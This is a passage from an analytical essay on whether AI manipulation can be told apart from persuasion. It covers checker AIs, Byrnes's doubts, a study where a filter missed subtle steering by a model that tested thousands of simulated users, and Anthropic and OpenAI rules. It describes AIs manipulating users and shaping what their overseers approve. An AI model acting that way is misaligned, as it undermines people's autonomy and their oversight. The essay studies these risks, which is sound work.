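If no rule can separate manipulation from persuasion, Ruth could use a second AI to check the messages she receives. Christiano has argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. This is clearest when a manipulator drafts many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, because a checker with equal skill can also predict that message's effect on Ruth and warn her.

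Christiano also describes how an AI could take a person's verdict into account without giving anyone a reason to distort it. The AI would treat Ruth's approval as evidence of what she would conclude after careful thought, and adjust for anything that had skewed it. Suppose a slanted report raises her rating of any plan, good or bad, by 12 points. An AI with this information would subtract 12, so the sender would gain nothing. If the staffing AI's own goal were to earn the approval Ruth would give after careful thought, it would also have no reason to send such a report. But he concedes that nobody has defined the ideal process of thought, and without a definition the developer can't check that the AI is subtracting the right amount.

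Wei Dai doubts that a checker could handle moral and philosophical argument. He imagines someone using an AI to have a long, friendly conversation with Christiano about ethics, secretly aiming to convert him to an ideology. If the conversation leads Christiano into a philosophical mistake that neither he nor his own AI can detect, the checker has nothing to report. Christiano thinks the checker might notice that the other side's errors keep pushing in the same direction. But he recognises that the checker sees only the message that arrived, not the drafts the manipulator rejected. It may detect that the message favours the ideology without being able to tell whether someone selected it for that reason or whether the honest arguments support the ideology.

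The filter used by Williams and colleagues gives some early evidence. The filter, GPT-4o-mini, recognised most of the open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler steering in the booking and advice settings, even though the model it was checking was small. That model didn't need to be very skilled at writing manipulative messages, because it could try variations on thousands of simulated users and keep what worked, while the filter had to judge conversations without that experience. If the same is true of real products, a checker may need companies' records of how users responded to many similar messages.

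### Whether human judgment is good enough

Byrnes concludes that none of the proposals he reviews gives him a definition that could guide the brain-like AIs he studies. Some fail for reasons not discussed above. For example, defining manipulation as whatever makes a person less of an agent would miss someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible, who can pursue them very cleverly. Limiting how large an effect the AI has on the world would also restrict honest advice, which can have large effects.

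Byrnes thinks the trouble lies in the concept of manipulation itself. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. This treats a person's will as uncaused, but everybody's desires depend on their biology and circumstances, and an AI that could predict people very well would find that its advice is one more cause among many. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes worries that an AI with both a strong goal and a rule against manipulation would gradually shift people's norms towards its goal while classifying everything it did as counsel.

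Some replies to Byrnes are more hopeful. One commenter argues that we can describe deception without free will, as telling someone falsehoods or partial truths that predictably mislead them into acting for your benefit. That works for Bob and Ahmed but not for final Alice, who may have no false beliefs. Another commenter grants that the problem can't be solved perfectly but thinks people can judge where to draw the line. This commenter thinks the result would be a future that people like a great deal, both by their present standards and by the ones they end up with.

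Byrnes considered relying on human judgment but objected that an AI could slowly change that judgment too. The objection is serious if the AI deals with everyone and people keep updating its rules. It is weaker in Ruth's hospital, where nurses who have never used the AI could read the messages it sent her, and staff could write down examples of unacceptable influence before switching it on. Their judgments would not depend on what the AI had done to Ruth. Armstrong, who is also sceptical of a general definition of manipulation, thinks an AI could plausibly learn to avoid clear cases such as threats, emotional abuse and slanted information.

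Byrnes declines to comment on language models. His argument gives developers of current systems a reason to collect people's judgments before an AI can influence them, but it doesn't show that such judgments are useless.

### What developers tell their models

Developers already give their models rules about manipulation, and these rules rely on disclosure, consent and endorsement to different extents.

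| Developer and subject | The rule | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on manipulation | No influence through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency" | The means used |
| Anthropic on deception | No creating false beliefs that people haven't consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening" | Prior and hypothetical consent |
| Anthropic on reliance | Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection" | Predicted reflective endorsement |
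| Anthropic on hidden aims | Claude doesn't pursue hidden agendas or lie about its reasoning | Disclosure |
| OpenAI on manipulation | The company won't allow uses of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or "undermining human autonomy" | None of the three |
| OpenAI on its own rules | People should be able to see the important rules behind a model's behaviour | Disclosure |

Anthropic's rules come from its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI's come from the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*. OpenAI's rule on manipulation is a commitment about how people may use its models, whereas Anthropic's describes how Claude should treat the person it is talking to.

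A tutor like Nadia's would break several of Anthropic's rules. Claude shouldn't tell even the white lies that many people consider harmless, so hypothetical consent, such as an estimate that Nadia would have accepted false praise, isn't enough. The company that runs the tutor can't authorise the praise on her behalf either, because businesses that build on Claude may not have it give users false information that could deceive them. But Claude can lie to Nadia without violating its honesty rules if she asks it to, because she has then actually consented.

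Anthropic's rule on reliance is harder to apply. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, and Claude can reasonably predict that she would endorse relying on it. The lonely man with the companion chatbot might also endorse his reliance, because the chatbot has replaced his friends. Anthropic partly deals with this by asking Claude to show people who rely on it for emotional support that it cares about their having other support. Claude can do this before he becomes dependent, without predicting what he would say afterwards.

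OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. The company wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and says it chose this because it values human autonomy. A model without its own goal of benefiting humanity has less reason to change people for their own good. But if it is rewarded when users are satisfied with how it follows their instructions, it may still have a reason to influence what they ask for, as the staffing AI had a reason to influence what Ruth would sign.
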